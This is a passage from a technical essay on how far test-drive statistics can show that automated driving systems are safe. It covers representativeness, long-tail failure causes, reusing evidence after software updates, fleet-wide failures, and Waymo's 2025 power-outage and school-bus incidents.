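3. The relevant features depend on the system, and in an open context nobody can list them all.
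4. The context changes, so a test that was representative may not remain so.
5. Statistics from test drives therefore cannot by themselves establish that a complex system is safe in an open context.

Their own wording is more conditional than this. They consider representativeness impossible for such a system "without a valid analysis" of its purpose, context and realisation, which leaves room for statistics once engineers have done that analysis. They do reject validation by distance alone, which they say people discussed early on for automated driving but never seriously applied.

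### Tests that differ from real use

A test doesn't have to match real use exactly. Importance sampling includes dangerous situations more often than they occur in real use, then corrects the result for this. Engineers can also make a test harder than real use and treat the result as an upper limit. For example, the simple Darmstadt AEB braked often at urban intersections and never on motorway stretches, so its braking rate at intersections is a cautious estimate for any mix of the two.

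But the researchers know this only because they measured both places. A system confused by overhead signs might do worse on motorways, which would make a test at intersections too easy. Requiring a test to be representative is therefore slightly too strict. The test can differ from use as long as engineers understand the differences, which still requires knowing what affects the system.

### Random sampling without a list

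The strongest objection to the claim that engineers must know the relevant features is that random sampling can produce a representative sample without that knowledge. Opinion pollsters, for example, don't need a list of everything that influences a vote, because a random sample from the electoral register tends to include every kind of voter in roughly the right proportion, including kinds they have never thought about.

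If engineers could draw separate kilometres at random from all customer driving, the formula for the zero-event test would apply with the average error rate of that driving, whether the errors happen at intersections, over steel plates or for a reason nobody has identified. If steel plates lie on one kilometre in 10,000, a random sample of 3.0 million km will contain about 300 such kilometres, even if the engineers have never thought of steel plates. The engineers would know that the sample is representative from how they drew it, so the second step of the argument is false as a general rule.

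A manufacturer can't draw a random sample of customers' driving before release, because customers haven't yet driven the car. Instead, it uses trained drivers on planned routes, in well-maintained cars. These routes also concentrate the test in a limited number of places. Suppose one design of overhead sign makes the car brake, and one town in 100 has such signs. A fleet that tests in 20 towns has an 82 percent chance of missing the sign entirely, whether it drives 3 million km there or 30 million. A random sample of 3 million km from all towns would include about 30,000 km in towns with the sign.

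More kilometres on the same roads therefore add less and less. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) argues that the value of each test mile quickly declines when a company tests repeatedly on motorways with little traffic.

Once customers own the cars, a manufacturer could choose 1,000 of 100,000 at random and record every activation for a year. This would give a sound estimate of the error rate without any list of features, but only for that software, in the places where those customers drove that year. To apply the result to a new version or another country, the manufacturer has to argue that the differences don't matter, which again requires knowledge of the features.

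For AEB, a manufacturer could come close to a random sample even before release by installing the new software in randomly chosen customers' cars and letting it process the sensor data without access to the brakes. As with replay, the existing cars would need the same sensors as the new model, and the method wouldn't work for a driverless system, because such a system influences the situations it meets. The objection from random sampling therefore succeeds for cars already in use and largely succeeds for an emergency function with familiar hardware, but it fails for a new driverless system, the case that concerns Poddey and colleagues most.

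### How complete a list has to be

A manufacturer that can't sample at random has to choose test routes and conditions from a list. The list can't be complete, but it only needs to include whatever changes the error rate appreciably. For a radar that only measures the distance to the car ahead, engineers can derive much of the list from physics, since they know how metal reflects radar waves and how rain weakens them. But for software that has learned to recognise pedestrians from millions of images, even the developers may not know which details of an image affect its output.

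The claim that nobody can list the relevant features is therefore much stronger for complex systems than for simple ones. Even for the simple radar, engineers can't tell from the list how many errors the omitted features would cause. They may believe the number is small, but they need other evidence to show it.

### When a test confirms a false belief

The people who design a system often also decide how to test it. If they overlook something in the design, they are likely to overlook it in the test too, and the test can then support a false belief. Poddey and colleagues call this a misleading argument and consider it much worse than missing evidence, because engineers have a chance to notice when evidence is missing.

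Suppose the engineers of an AEB system think of a pedestrian as an upright figure on two legs and develop the detection software accordingly. To count missed activations after a test drive, they search the recordings with a second program that looks for the same kind of figure. The recordings contain 10,000 cases in which the car should brake for someone crossing its path, 9,800 with a person on foot and 200 with a wheelchair user. The system fails to brake for one person on foot and 50 wheelchair users.

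The search program finds only the people on foot, so the engineers calculate a miss rate of one in 9,800. The true rate is 51 in 10,000, or about one in 196. If they drive ten times as far, they will find about ten misses in 98,000 cases. The estimate will be more precise but no closer to the true rate, and the engineers will have more reason to trust it. Crashes won't reveal the problem either, because the test driver brakes for the wheelchair users.

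In this example, the engineers could discover their mistake by reviewing every time the driver braked hard and the system did not. That check doesn't depend on their idea of a pedestrian. A random sample of customers' driving would not be enough, because sampling only determines which kilometres the engineers examine, and they would still have to recognise the errors. The sample would include the wheelchair users, but the search program would still miss them.

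A system can also be safe for reasons its engineers don't understand. Suppose it does brake for wheelchair users, but only because the radar picks up their chairs' metal frames. The engineers see good results and conclude that their idea of a pedestrian works. If a later update makes the system ignore weak radar reflections near the kerb, it may stop braking for wheelchair users, and a test with the old search program will not detect the change. Poddey and colleagues warn that a solution that is valid by chance can become invalid without anyone noticing.

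They don't say how often misleading arguments occur in practice, but their analysis shows that they can occur. This possibility gives manufacturers a reason to have other people define and count the errors, using other methods. It also limits what a large number of kilometres can prove, because more driving doesn't correct a mistake in how errors are counted.

### Measuring representativeness

Several research groups have tried to turn representativeness into a number. They describe the test and the real driving by the same conditions, such as weather and type of road, and calculate how far apart the two distributions are. Langner and colleagues compare open-road test data with reference statistics for the design domain. Hiller and colleagues take their reference statistics from map data, weather services, traffic counters and accident databases. A common measure for such comparisons is the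 total variation distance:

D = ½ × sum over all categories of |share in the test − share in real use|

If test cars drive 30 percent of their distance at night and customers drive 20 percent, D is 0.1. A value of 0 means the shares are identical, and 1 means test and customer driving have no category in common.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, object that most earlier measures treat the reference data as the truth, although those data may be sparse. Their Bayesian method starts from a prior estimate of how common each category is in real use and updates it with observations:

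estimated share = (s × prior share + observed count) / (s + number of observations)

The strength s is the number of observations the prior estimate is worth. Because nobody knows the right value, the researchers use a range of values. This is a form of imprecise probability, in which a set of priors replaces a single prior, and it produces a range of distances. If the range of distances is wide, the answer depends heavily on prior beliefs, and engineers should collect more data.

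The researchers demonstrate the method with 32 categories, formed by combining five two-valued conditions: clear or adverse weather, motorway or urban road, day or night, light or heavy traffic, and speeds up to or above 50 km/h. They test it on a synthetic set of 1,600 scenarios in which they deliberately made difficult conditions more common. With prior strengths from 5 to 20, they obtain distances between 0.0011 and 0.0045 and conclude that the scenarios are highly representative.

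This result is hard to reconcile with the way they built the scenarios. By their stated weights, adverse weather makes up about 38 percent of the test scenarios but only 30 percent of the prior estimate of real use. That difference of 8 percentage points in a single condition implies a distance of at least 0.08 between the test scenarios and the prior estimate. The reported distance is much smaller and doubles whenever the prior strength doubles. This would happen if the researchers had used the test scenarios as the observations for estimating real use, in which case the test would be representative mainly because of how they made the estimate.

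Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues present the example as an illustration. They acknowledge that the two distributions often come from the same limited data and can share its biases, a problem they leave to later work. The example therefore shows how to perform the calculation, but it is not evidence that the method can identify a representative test.

Even with independent data, the distance covers only the listed conditions. None of the 32 categories accounts for steel plates or electric scooters, so a test that includes neither can still score a perfect 0. Adding conditions soon makes the method impractical, because 20 conditions with two values each give more than a million categories, and 1,600 scenarios would leave nearly all of them empty. The researchers suggest models that include only the relevant dependencies between conditions, but engineers have to know which dependencies are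 relevant.

A small total variation distance can also hide a large difference in risk. Suppose the Darmstadt AEB brakes only at urban intersections, which make up 1 percent of the test distance and 2 percent of the distance customers drive, with the rest on motorways in both cases. The total variation distance is only 0.01, but customers experience twice as many braking events per kilometre as expected from the test.

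These measures are more useful for finding a bad test than for confirming a good one. If a fleet has hardly driven at night in the rain, the comparison will show the gap, and the manufacturer can send the cars out again to collect more data in those conditions.

### Roads and rules that change

Even a perfectly random sample describes traffic only during the period in which engineers collected it. Suppose a system brakes unnecessarily once per two million km, half the tolerable rate of one event per million km. A city then allows cyclists to ride against the traffic in one-way streets, and the system sometimes brakes for cyclists who would have passed safely. If such streets make up 1 percent of its driving and it brakes unnecessarily there once every 10,000 km, the change adds one event per million km. The total rate triples to 1.5 events per million km, 50 percent above the limit. Even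 a system that had only a tenth of the tolerable rate before the change would now exceed the limit, with 1.1 events per million km.

New kinds of vehicle affect the average error rate more gradually. When electric scooters first appear, they add little to it because drivers rarely meet one. They add more as they become common, and a manufacturer that monitors its cars may notice the trend before it becomes serious. An assistance system also benefits from its driver, who can learn about a new rule or recognise a strange vehicle without a software update.

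Many changes in context make no difference to a particular system. New advertising on shop fronts may cause a camera to make errors, but it is unlikely to affect a radar. The context is certain to change, but how much a given change raises the error rate depends on the system, and Poddey and colleagues offer no estimate. Because nobody can know the effect of changes that haven't happened yet, they want manufacturers to keep checking their assumptions after release.

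### Old kilometres and new software

Manufacturers also change the system, and an update can make previously irrelevant features matter. If every update invalidated all earlier test kilometres, a frequently updated car could not complete a long test.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that a test supports a claim about reliability only if it used the same version of the software. According to the report, using data from earlier versions is probably infeasible for parts that rely on machine learning, because nobody can explain in enough detail how the models work. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues consider it an open question whether manufacturers must repeat their tests after every major or minor update.

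Some researchers have looked for ways to count old kilometres as partial evidence when there is good reason to think that the new version is at least as safe. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) develops a conservative Bayesian method for cases where a system is replaced by one thought to be better. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to automated cars, and considers both a new software version and a move to another city, since the mathematics is the same.

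Let A be the old version and B the new one. The manufacturer has confidence θ that A meets a very strict engineering goal, and confidence φ that B is no worse than A. A has covered a miles without a death and B has covered b. In the worst case that fits these beliefs, the odds that B's death rate is below the limit p are approximately:

odds = (θ + φ − 1) / [(1 − θ) × e^(−p(a + b)) + (1 − φ) × e^(−pb)]

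The two terms in the denominator represent two cases in which B is too dangerous. Either both versions are too dangerous, or only B is. Clean miles with A make the first case less likely, but only miles with B can make the second less likely, because A could be almost perfect while B is not.

The table applies the full version of their formula to the earlier example, in which a manufacturer with 90 percent prior confidence in A needed 69 million miles. It shows how far B must drive without a death to give 95 percent confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers.

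| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Miles for B without any miles from A (million) | Miles for B after 69 million clean miles with A (million) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69 | 0 |
| 99% | 79 | 19 |
| 95% | 112 | 73 |
| 80% | 194 | 177 |

If the manufacturer is certain that B is no worse, every old mile counts in full. With 1 percent doubt, B has to drive 19 million more miles. At 80 percent confidence, 69 million old miles reduce the new miles required by only 17 million, and B has to drive much further than A did. Zhao and colleagues give about 170 million miles for this case and call it an apparent paradox. They explain that A benefited from strong confidence in a specific engineering goal, whereas for B the manufacturer has only the weaker claim that it is probably no worse than A. They advise against discarding the old evidence and suggest comparing the results with and without it.

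An extremely long record for the old version, A, can even increase the distance that the new version, B, must drive. At 80 percent confidence, the distance required for B stops falling once A has driven about 360 million miles without a death, and then slowly rises. The longer A drives without a death, the more plausible it becomes that A is nearly perfect, and therefore that any difference between the versions is for the worse. This effect comes from assuming the worst about everything the manufacturer hasn't specified, but it does show that an excellent record for A can't replace knowledge of B.

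Kilometres driven before an update are therefore most useful when the manufacturer has good reason to be nearly certain that the update did no harm. This may be possible for a small, isolated change, such as a corrected warning text, if engineers can show that it cannot affect braking. It is much harder after they retrain a neural network, because its behaviour may change in situations unrelated to the reason for the update. Replaying recordings through both versions can help, but it compares them only in recorded situations.

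Zhao and colleagues discuss another case in which the old record might still apply. If the separate safety function described earlier prevents most accidents and stays the same, the car's overall failure rate may remain roughly constant as its main software changes. They call this a first approximation because new software also changes which failures the safety function has to catch.

Confidence that a new version is no worse than the old one can also be badly mistaken. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of a long-established aircraft, as an example of how wrong a safety assessment made before operation can be. Strigini (2025) illustrated the effect of doubt about an assessment in a workshop talk. If there is a 90 percent chance that a system fails once in 10 million missions and a 10 percent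 chance that it fails once in 100, the average probability of failure is about one in 1,000, and nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the assessment is wrong.

### A new season with the same car

Similar reasoning applies if the car stays the same and the conditions change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. In their invented example, 14 percent of winter scenarios and 9 percent of summer scenarios are adverse, which they use to support 90 percent confidence that the car is at least as safe in summer. They also assume 80 percent confidence, for each season, that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. They then ask how confident one can be that its summer failure rate is at most one in 1,000.

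They conclude that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. They also report that adding the 1,000 winter scenarios to 200 summer ones raises the confidence from 84.4 to 89.9 percent. These results are hard to reconcile, because by the same model that increase would take about 550 additional summer scenarios. In either case, a winter scenario provides less evidence than a summer one, and the benefit of winter scenarios levels off as more are added.

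The 90 percent confidence is also a judgement based on a list of adverse conditions. If the list includes rain and darkness but omits the larger number of cyclists in summer, the car could make more errors in summer despite the better weather. The calculation is conservative only relative to the engineers' beliefs. The researchers leave software updates, with or without a change of context, to future work.

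### The quality of old records

Manufacturers can reuse kilometres driven with an older software version only if the records contain enough detail. Suppose an update reduces missed activations but makes false ones more common. If the records list only "errors" without specifying the kind, engineers cannot tell how the update should affect the total. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) finds that records that do not distinguish false alarms from missed detections can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when engineers try to use them cautiously.

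A useful record of a test drive includes, for example, the software version, the sensor data and the conditions at the time, such as a dry urban road in daylight. Engineers can then select the old driving that resembles the new use. But they can select directly only by conditions that someone recorded. If nobody noted whether there were steel plates on the road, engineers would have to work that out from the sensor data.

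### Releasing a new version in stages

A manufacturer can also collect representative kilometres by releasing the new system to a few customers first. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes using safe operation at each stage to justify the next, while keeping the risk at every stage acceptably low. The manufacturer then only has to show that an accident is unlikely during the next, limited period, rather than prove a very low accident rate at the outset.

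Under the earlier flat-prior prediction, the first stage after 3.0 million clean kilometres could cover roughly 158,000 km at 95 percent confidence, and each later stage could be slightly longer. The manufacturer would need 14 successful stages to double the total distance. Stronger prior evidence would allow longer stages, and Bishop and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to include it.

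Customers drive differently from test drivers and take different routes. Staged release reduces this problem, especially if the manufacturer chooses the first customers at random. But results from earlier stages apply to a later one only if the stages are similar. A manufacturer that starts in a dry, sunny city and then expands to a snowy one can't simply add together the distances driven in each. If it also updates the software between stages, it has to justify again how much of the earlier driving it counts.

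## Unseen hazards, rare causes and failures shared by a whole fleet

Two systems can each fail once per million km, one from a single cause and the other from 1,000 causes that each lead to a failure once per billion km. A zero-event test can't distinguish them, because the chance of passing depends only on the total failure rate. But fixing one cause would eliminate all of the first system's failures and only 0.1% of the second's.

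Suppose two systems each fail about once per million km, the first from a single cause and the second from 1,000 equally likely causes. Each drives 10 million km and fails about ten times, after which engineers remove every cause they have seen. The first system is then almost certainly fixed, since the chance that its only cause never appeared is about one in 22,000. In the second, engineers have found about ten of the 1,000 causes, so the failure rate falls by about 1 percent, from 1 to 0.99 per million km. Another 10 million km would produce about ten more failures, nearly all from causes nobody had seen before. Halving the original rate would take about 690 million km of driving in total.

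### Why repairs stop helping

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long warned that the surprises driverless cars meet may have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which each rare event is very unlikely but there are so many of them that together they make up a large part of the risk. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he writes that if this is the case, a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never make the cars acceptably safe.

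Most real systems probably lie between the two extremes. Suppose half of the failure rate comes from five causes that each occur once per 10 million km, and the other half from 500 causes that each occur once per billion km. Over the first 50 million km, repairs reduce the failure rate by 52 percent. Over the next 50 million km, they reduce the remaining rate by only 6 percent, because the five frequent causes are gone. Engineers who extrapolated from the early progress would be far too optimistic. The forum post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* describes the same pattern in a self-driving car project, where the easy problems soon run out, and concludes that iterative improvement can't deal with a long tail.

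That conclusion is too strong for a large enough fleet. A commercial fleet that covers a billion km a year with the second system would reveal 63 percent of the causes of its failures in the first year, so repairs could remove most of the risk. But there would also be almost three failures a day across the fleet on average, with customers on board. Squair (2018), in *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash*, relays Koopman's related point that very rare events become visible when a company puts ten times as many vehicles on the road. The risk per kilometre may be no higher than in testing, although the public hears of many more failures.

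Koopman doesn't give a measured distribution of causes, and some evidence seems to point the other way. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90 percent of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They argue that testers should therefore check basic driving skills as well as rare cases. However, we can't infer much about relative risk from this percentage without knowing how much of the driving took place in ordinary conditions. If 95 percent of the distance was driven in ordinary conditions, unusual conditions were still about twice as dangerous per kilometre.

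A crash in ordinary conditions can also have a rare cause. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, including new combinations of familiar things. For example, if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, a car should stop, wait for the pedestrian to let go and cross, and then continue. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign around. People, poles and stop signs are common in training data, but the correct behaviour depends on how they are combined. A crash report might describe either scene as normal traffic on a clear day.

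### Estimating what has not yet appeared

Engineers can estimate how much of the failure rate comes from causes they haven't seen. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It uses the number of causes that have appeared exactly once:

probability that the next failure has a new cause ≈ causes seen once / failures observed

If most of the causes of failure seen in a test have appeared several times, the test has probably found most of the causes that matter, but if nearly every failure has had a different cause, many more are likely to remain undiscovered.

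The same idea gives a rate per kilometre. A cause that occurs r times per km on average has a probability of e^(−rd) of staying hidden over a distance d, in which case it contributes r to the unseen failure rate. Its probability of appearing exactly once is rd × e^(−rd), which is d times its expected contribution to the unseen rate. Adding up all the causes gives:

unseen failure rate ≈ causes seen once / distance driven

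In the first system of the thought experiment, all ten failures have the same cause, so no cause has appeared exactly once and the estimate is zero. In the second system, there is a 96 percent chance that the ten failures have ten different causes. If they do, the estimate is ten failures per 10 million km, or 1 per million km, close to the true value of 0.99.

An estimate from so few failures is rough. Ten causes each seen once are compatible with a rate of about 0.5 to 1.8 failures per million km from unseen causes. An estimate of zero doesn't prove that no causes remain. If the unseen causes are all very rare, the formula for the zero-event test gives a 95 percent upper confidence limit of 0.3 failures per million km on their combined rate.

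Engineers also have to leave each cause in place while they count failures, or work out how often it would have recurred. If they repaired the first system after its first failure, they would record its only cause as seen once, and the estimate would wrongly suggest that more causes remain.

The estimate depends even more on what counts as one cause. Koopman's team tested an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones. Suppose a car fails to detect ten pedestrians for ten different reasons of this kind. If the engineers record "missed pedestrian" ten times, the formula gives a zero probability that the next failure will have a new cause. If they record each reason separately, the formula implies that the next failure will almost certainly have a new cause. The most useful definition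 of a cause is whatever a single repair would remove, but engineers may not know what a repair will remove until they have tried it.

Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that industry safety standards emphasise reducing the risk from specifically identified hazards, which fits poorly with driving in an open world. In the second system, for example, engineers could identify and remove every hazard that appeared in 10 million km and reduce the failure rate by only 1 percent.

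Even a good estimate of the unseen failure rate does not show how severe those failures will be. Suppose one in 100 unseen causes in the second system kills someone whenever it occurs. The system would then cause a death about every 100 million km, compared with one per 146 million km on US roads at the 2025 rate. Yet there would be a 90 percent chance that none of the ten failures in the test came from a deadly cause. Koopman compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. A sample of a million Powerball tickets would contain many small prizes but have only a 0.3 percent chance of including the grand prize, which has odds of one in 292 million.

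Like any result from old kilometres, the estimate also says nothing about causes that new software or a new city may add.

### Whether software failures have a probability

These calculations assign probabilities to failures that come from design mistakes. Some engineers object to this in principle, because they think an outcome fixed in advance has no probability. A program doesn't wear out, and if it fails on an input, it will fail again whenever it receives the same input in the same state. Functional safety standards call failures that follow from errors in the design or the software systematic, and distinguish them from random hardware failures, such as a chip wearing out. ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware failures but not for systematic ones.

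Littlewood and Strigini answered this in their 1993 paper on ultrahigh dependability. They accept that the program responds to a given input in a fixed way, but the inputs arrive at random. Suppose a car always brakes for one design of overhead sign when the sun is low behind it. Nobody can predict when a car will next meet that combination, so the failures occur irregularly, just as hardware failures do. Their rate is:

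failure rate = sum of the frequencies of all situations in which the software fails

This rate depends on traffic as well as on software. Engineers are also uncertain about which situations the sum includes, and a test drive reduces that uncertainty by sampling them. The objection from determinism therefore doesn't rule out statistics. The objection is also weaker for modern driving software, which Liu and colleagues describe as inherently non-deterministic because it relies on deep learning.

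Hardware and software failures still differ in practice. If a chip wears out in one car, the same chip in most other cars will probably keep working for now. But if one car's software misreads a sign, every car with the same software will probably misread it too, because the whole fleet shares any flaw in the design.

Strigini describes the same difficulty for aircraft in a mailing-list post on *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. In retrospect, most types of large airliner have had few accidents. When regulators certify a new type, they have to decide whether it will be equally safe or is one of the rare types that kill many people before anyone fixes the design. Thousands of test flights can reveal a lot about the new type, but they all test a single design.

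### When kilometres are the wrong unit

The Poisson model can still hold when every car runs identical software. If 1,000 cars meet the overhead sign on different days and in different places, their failures are spread out and engineers can count them per kilometre. The model no longer holds if one event, such as a power cut or a faulty map update, affects many cars at once.

Suppose 1,000 cars drive 100 million km a year, and once every ten years on average an event makes all of them fail on the same evening. That is 1,000 failures per billion km, or an average of one per million km. Suppose this is also the highest rate allowed. To show at 95 percent confidence that the rate is below this limit, the zero-event test requires 3.0 million km without a failure, which the fleet covers in eleven days. The chance that the event falls within those days is only 0.3 percent, so a system exactly at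 the limit passes 99.7 percent of the time, although the test is supposed to let it pass only 5 percent of the time. Even after a full year, the chance of having seen no failure is still 90 percent.

For an event like this, each additional car provides almost no new evidence, because all the cars are exposed to the same evening. Engineers should instead count the number of separate opportunities for the event to occur. If a company operates in ten cities for a year without a city-wide event, it has ten city-years of evidence. The highest rate compatible with this at 95 percent confidence is:

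−ln(0.05) / 10 = 0.30 per city-year

The company can't rule out that such an event happens in each city about once every three years, regardless of whether its cars drove one million km or one billion. To show that the rate is below one event in 50 years per city, it would need 150 city-years without an event, for example 15 years in ten cities.

The table shows the same reasoning applied to a hypothetical fleet that drives 100 million km across ten cities in one year, receives twelve software releases and has no failures of any kind.

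| Kind of failure | Exposure in one year | Highest rate compatible with no failures, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One car misreads an object | 100 million km | 0.03 per million km |
| A power cut stops cars across a city | 10 city-years | 0.3 per city-year |
| A software release contains a dangerous defect | 12 releases | 22 percent of releases |
| A data centre used by every car fails | 1 fleet-year | 3 per year |

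Even these figures are too favourable if the units aren't independent. A winter storm can reach several of the ten cities at once, and releases that share most of their code may share a defect. The harm may also grow faster than the number of cars involved, because one stopped car is usually a nuisance but 100 can block the routes that tow trucks and ambulances need.

### The San Francisco power outage

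Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had a failure of this kind on 20 December 2025. A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The company was already relying on a large driving record. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), which Waymo published days later, cites more than 100 million miles without a driver.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In some cases they also request confirmation from a remote assistant, a person in a control centre, and wait for the answer before proceeding. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) describes a day when this arrangement failed. The first lights went dark around noon, and the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and answers took longer, so some cars remained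 at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it in most areas the next day.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the commission's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96 percent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says that not all the stops involved dark traffic lights, since the count includes cars held up by congestion or other drivers. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day.

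The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports from a city hearing in March 2026 that workers had to retrieve vehicles manually at least 63 times. At least three vehicles hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The agency also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have confused stops with vehicles, because Waymo had only 829 robotaxis in the area.

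The immediate cause was a queue of requests for remote assistance. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote operators it has for each car, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 20 operators each need 30 seconds per request, so that together they can answer 40 a minute. Cars rarely wait long at 30 requests a minute, but at 50 the backlog grows by ten every minute, and after an hour a new request waits 15 minutes. A system can therefore work well for years and then fail within an hour, even though no individual car has become worse at driving.

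Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. Its earlier miles could therefore show that a car handles a dark traffic light well and that the control centre copes with a few dozen requests. They could show how the service would perform in a large outage only if one had occurred with a similar number of cars on the road. City-years from when Waymo had a much smaller fleet provide little evidence of this, because the number of requests grows with the number of cars.

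Engineers could have found the weakness with a calculation, without any driving. They could have estimated how many dark traffic lights the fleet would meet in a large outage, multiplied this by the share that leads to a request for help, and compared the result with the number of assistants. Koopman recommends this kind of planning for sudden surges, and for hurricanes and earthquakes that companies have not yet experienced.

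Waymo responded by adding an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. Once a region is marked, cars no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark lights, according to a Waymo director quoted in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). This removes the queue caused by those requests, but it also removes a human check from thousands of crossings on the same evening. If the software misjudges a certain kind of dark intersection, more cars may make the same mistake.

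The repair may not help when cars block one another. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that clearing them could require moving particular cars first. This is difficult if the company's software and assistants treat each car as independent.

An assistance system would not have had this problem, because every car has its own driver. Drivers can also make mistakes in a power cut, but they don't have to wait for one another's attention. So besides lowering the rate of harm per error, supervising drivers make it less likely that the whole fleet stops at once.

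### School buses

In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing or stop arms extended. Drivers in the United States generally have to wait for such buses because children may be crossing. The company recalled 3,067 vehicles in December and gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The software included a function meant to keep cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' actions. After this change, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and make it drive on to clear the road. The function had not caused this behaviour before the release.

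Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. The first known incident occurred on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo installed new software in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It linked 12 traffic citations to the defect and reported no collisions.

No amount of driving before the August release could have revealed this behaviour, because the combination that caused it didn't exist yet. The relevant exposure is the number of stopped school buses encountered by cars running the new software. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Waymo as saying that its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week. If there were 2,000 encounters a week and the defect affected one in 1,000, there would be two incidents in an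 average week. Monitoring after release can therefore find such a defect quickly, but only after cars have started passing stopped buses with children nearby.

Before the release, engineers might have caught the defect by replaying recordings of earlier encounters in which the car waited correctly and checking whether the new software would have driven on. Replay suits this check, as it suits emergency braking, because only the first change in behaviour matters. It would have worked only if the recordings included the circumstances that triggered the defect and someone had thought to check school buses after a change to the prediction software.

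The incidents continued after the repair. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) cites a letter of 20 November in which the Austin school district counted five incidents that month after software updates. By late January, the district had recorded 23 since the start of the school year, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026). Schools in Atlanta had recorded nine since May 2025, three months before the August release, so some of those may have had a different cause.

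One later incident certainly involved a different mechanism. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describe an empty Waymo car that stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car then prompted a remote human assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped.

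The November software update could not have prevented that mistake. Recording all the incidents as "passed a school bus" would make it look as if a single cause had survived its repair, when there were at least two causes. Koopman lists four ways remote assistance can fail: the car doesn't request help, the assistant misunderstands the scene, the assistant lacks the time or control to resolve it, or the assistant makes a mistake that the car can't correct. Lack of time was the main problem in the power outage, while the school bus incident involved a wrong answer. He also says that retraining a car on an edge case sometimes doesn't work. He suspects that unwanted behavior is harder to remove from driving software trained as a single unit, but calls this speculation.

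In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal review of whether the recall had worked. The review covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The total number of incidents is not public. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, and NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion.

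Most of the incidents could have happened after the repair even if it worked, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose NHTSA counted 100 incidents, 40 in the two months before the repair was complete and 60 in about nine months of school after it. The monthly number would have fallen by two thirds, from 20 to fewer than seven. To judge the repair, the agency needs to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered in each period, and which of the later incidents had the original cause.

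## What crash records of vehicles in use can show

After a system is released, customers and passengers cover far more distance with it than a test fleet does, and some of its errors end up in crash records. To judge its safety from those records, researchers have to compare them with the crash records of other cars for driving that is similar in amount and kind.

### How researchers build a comparison

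The usual result is a rate ratio:

rate ratio = (system's crashes / system's distance) / (benchmark crashes / benchmark distance)

A ratio of 0.32 means 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than the benchmark, which is normally human drivers in the same area.

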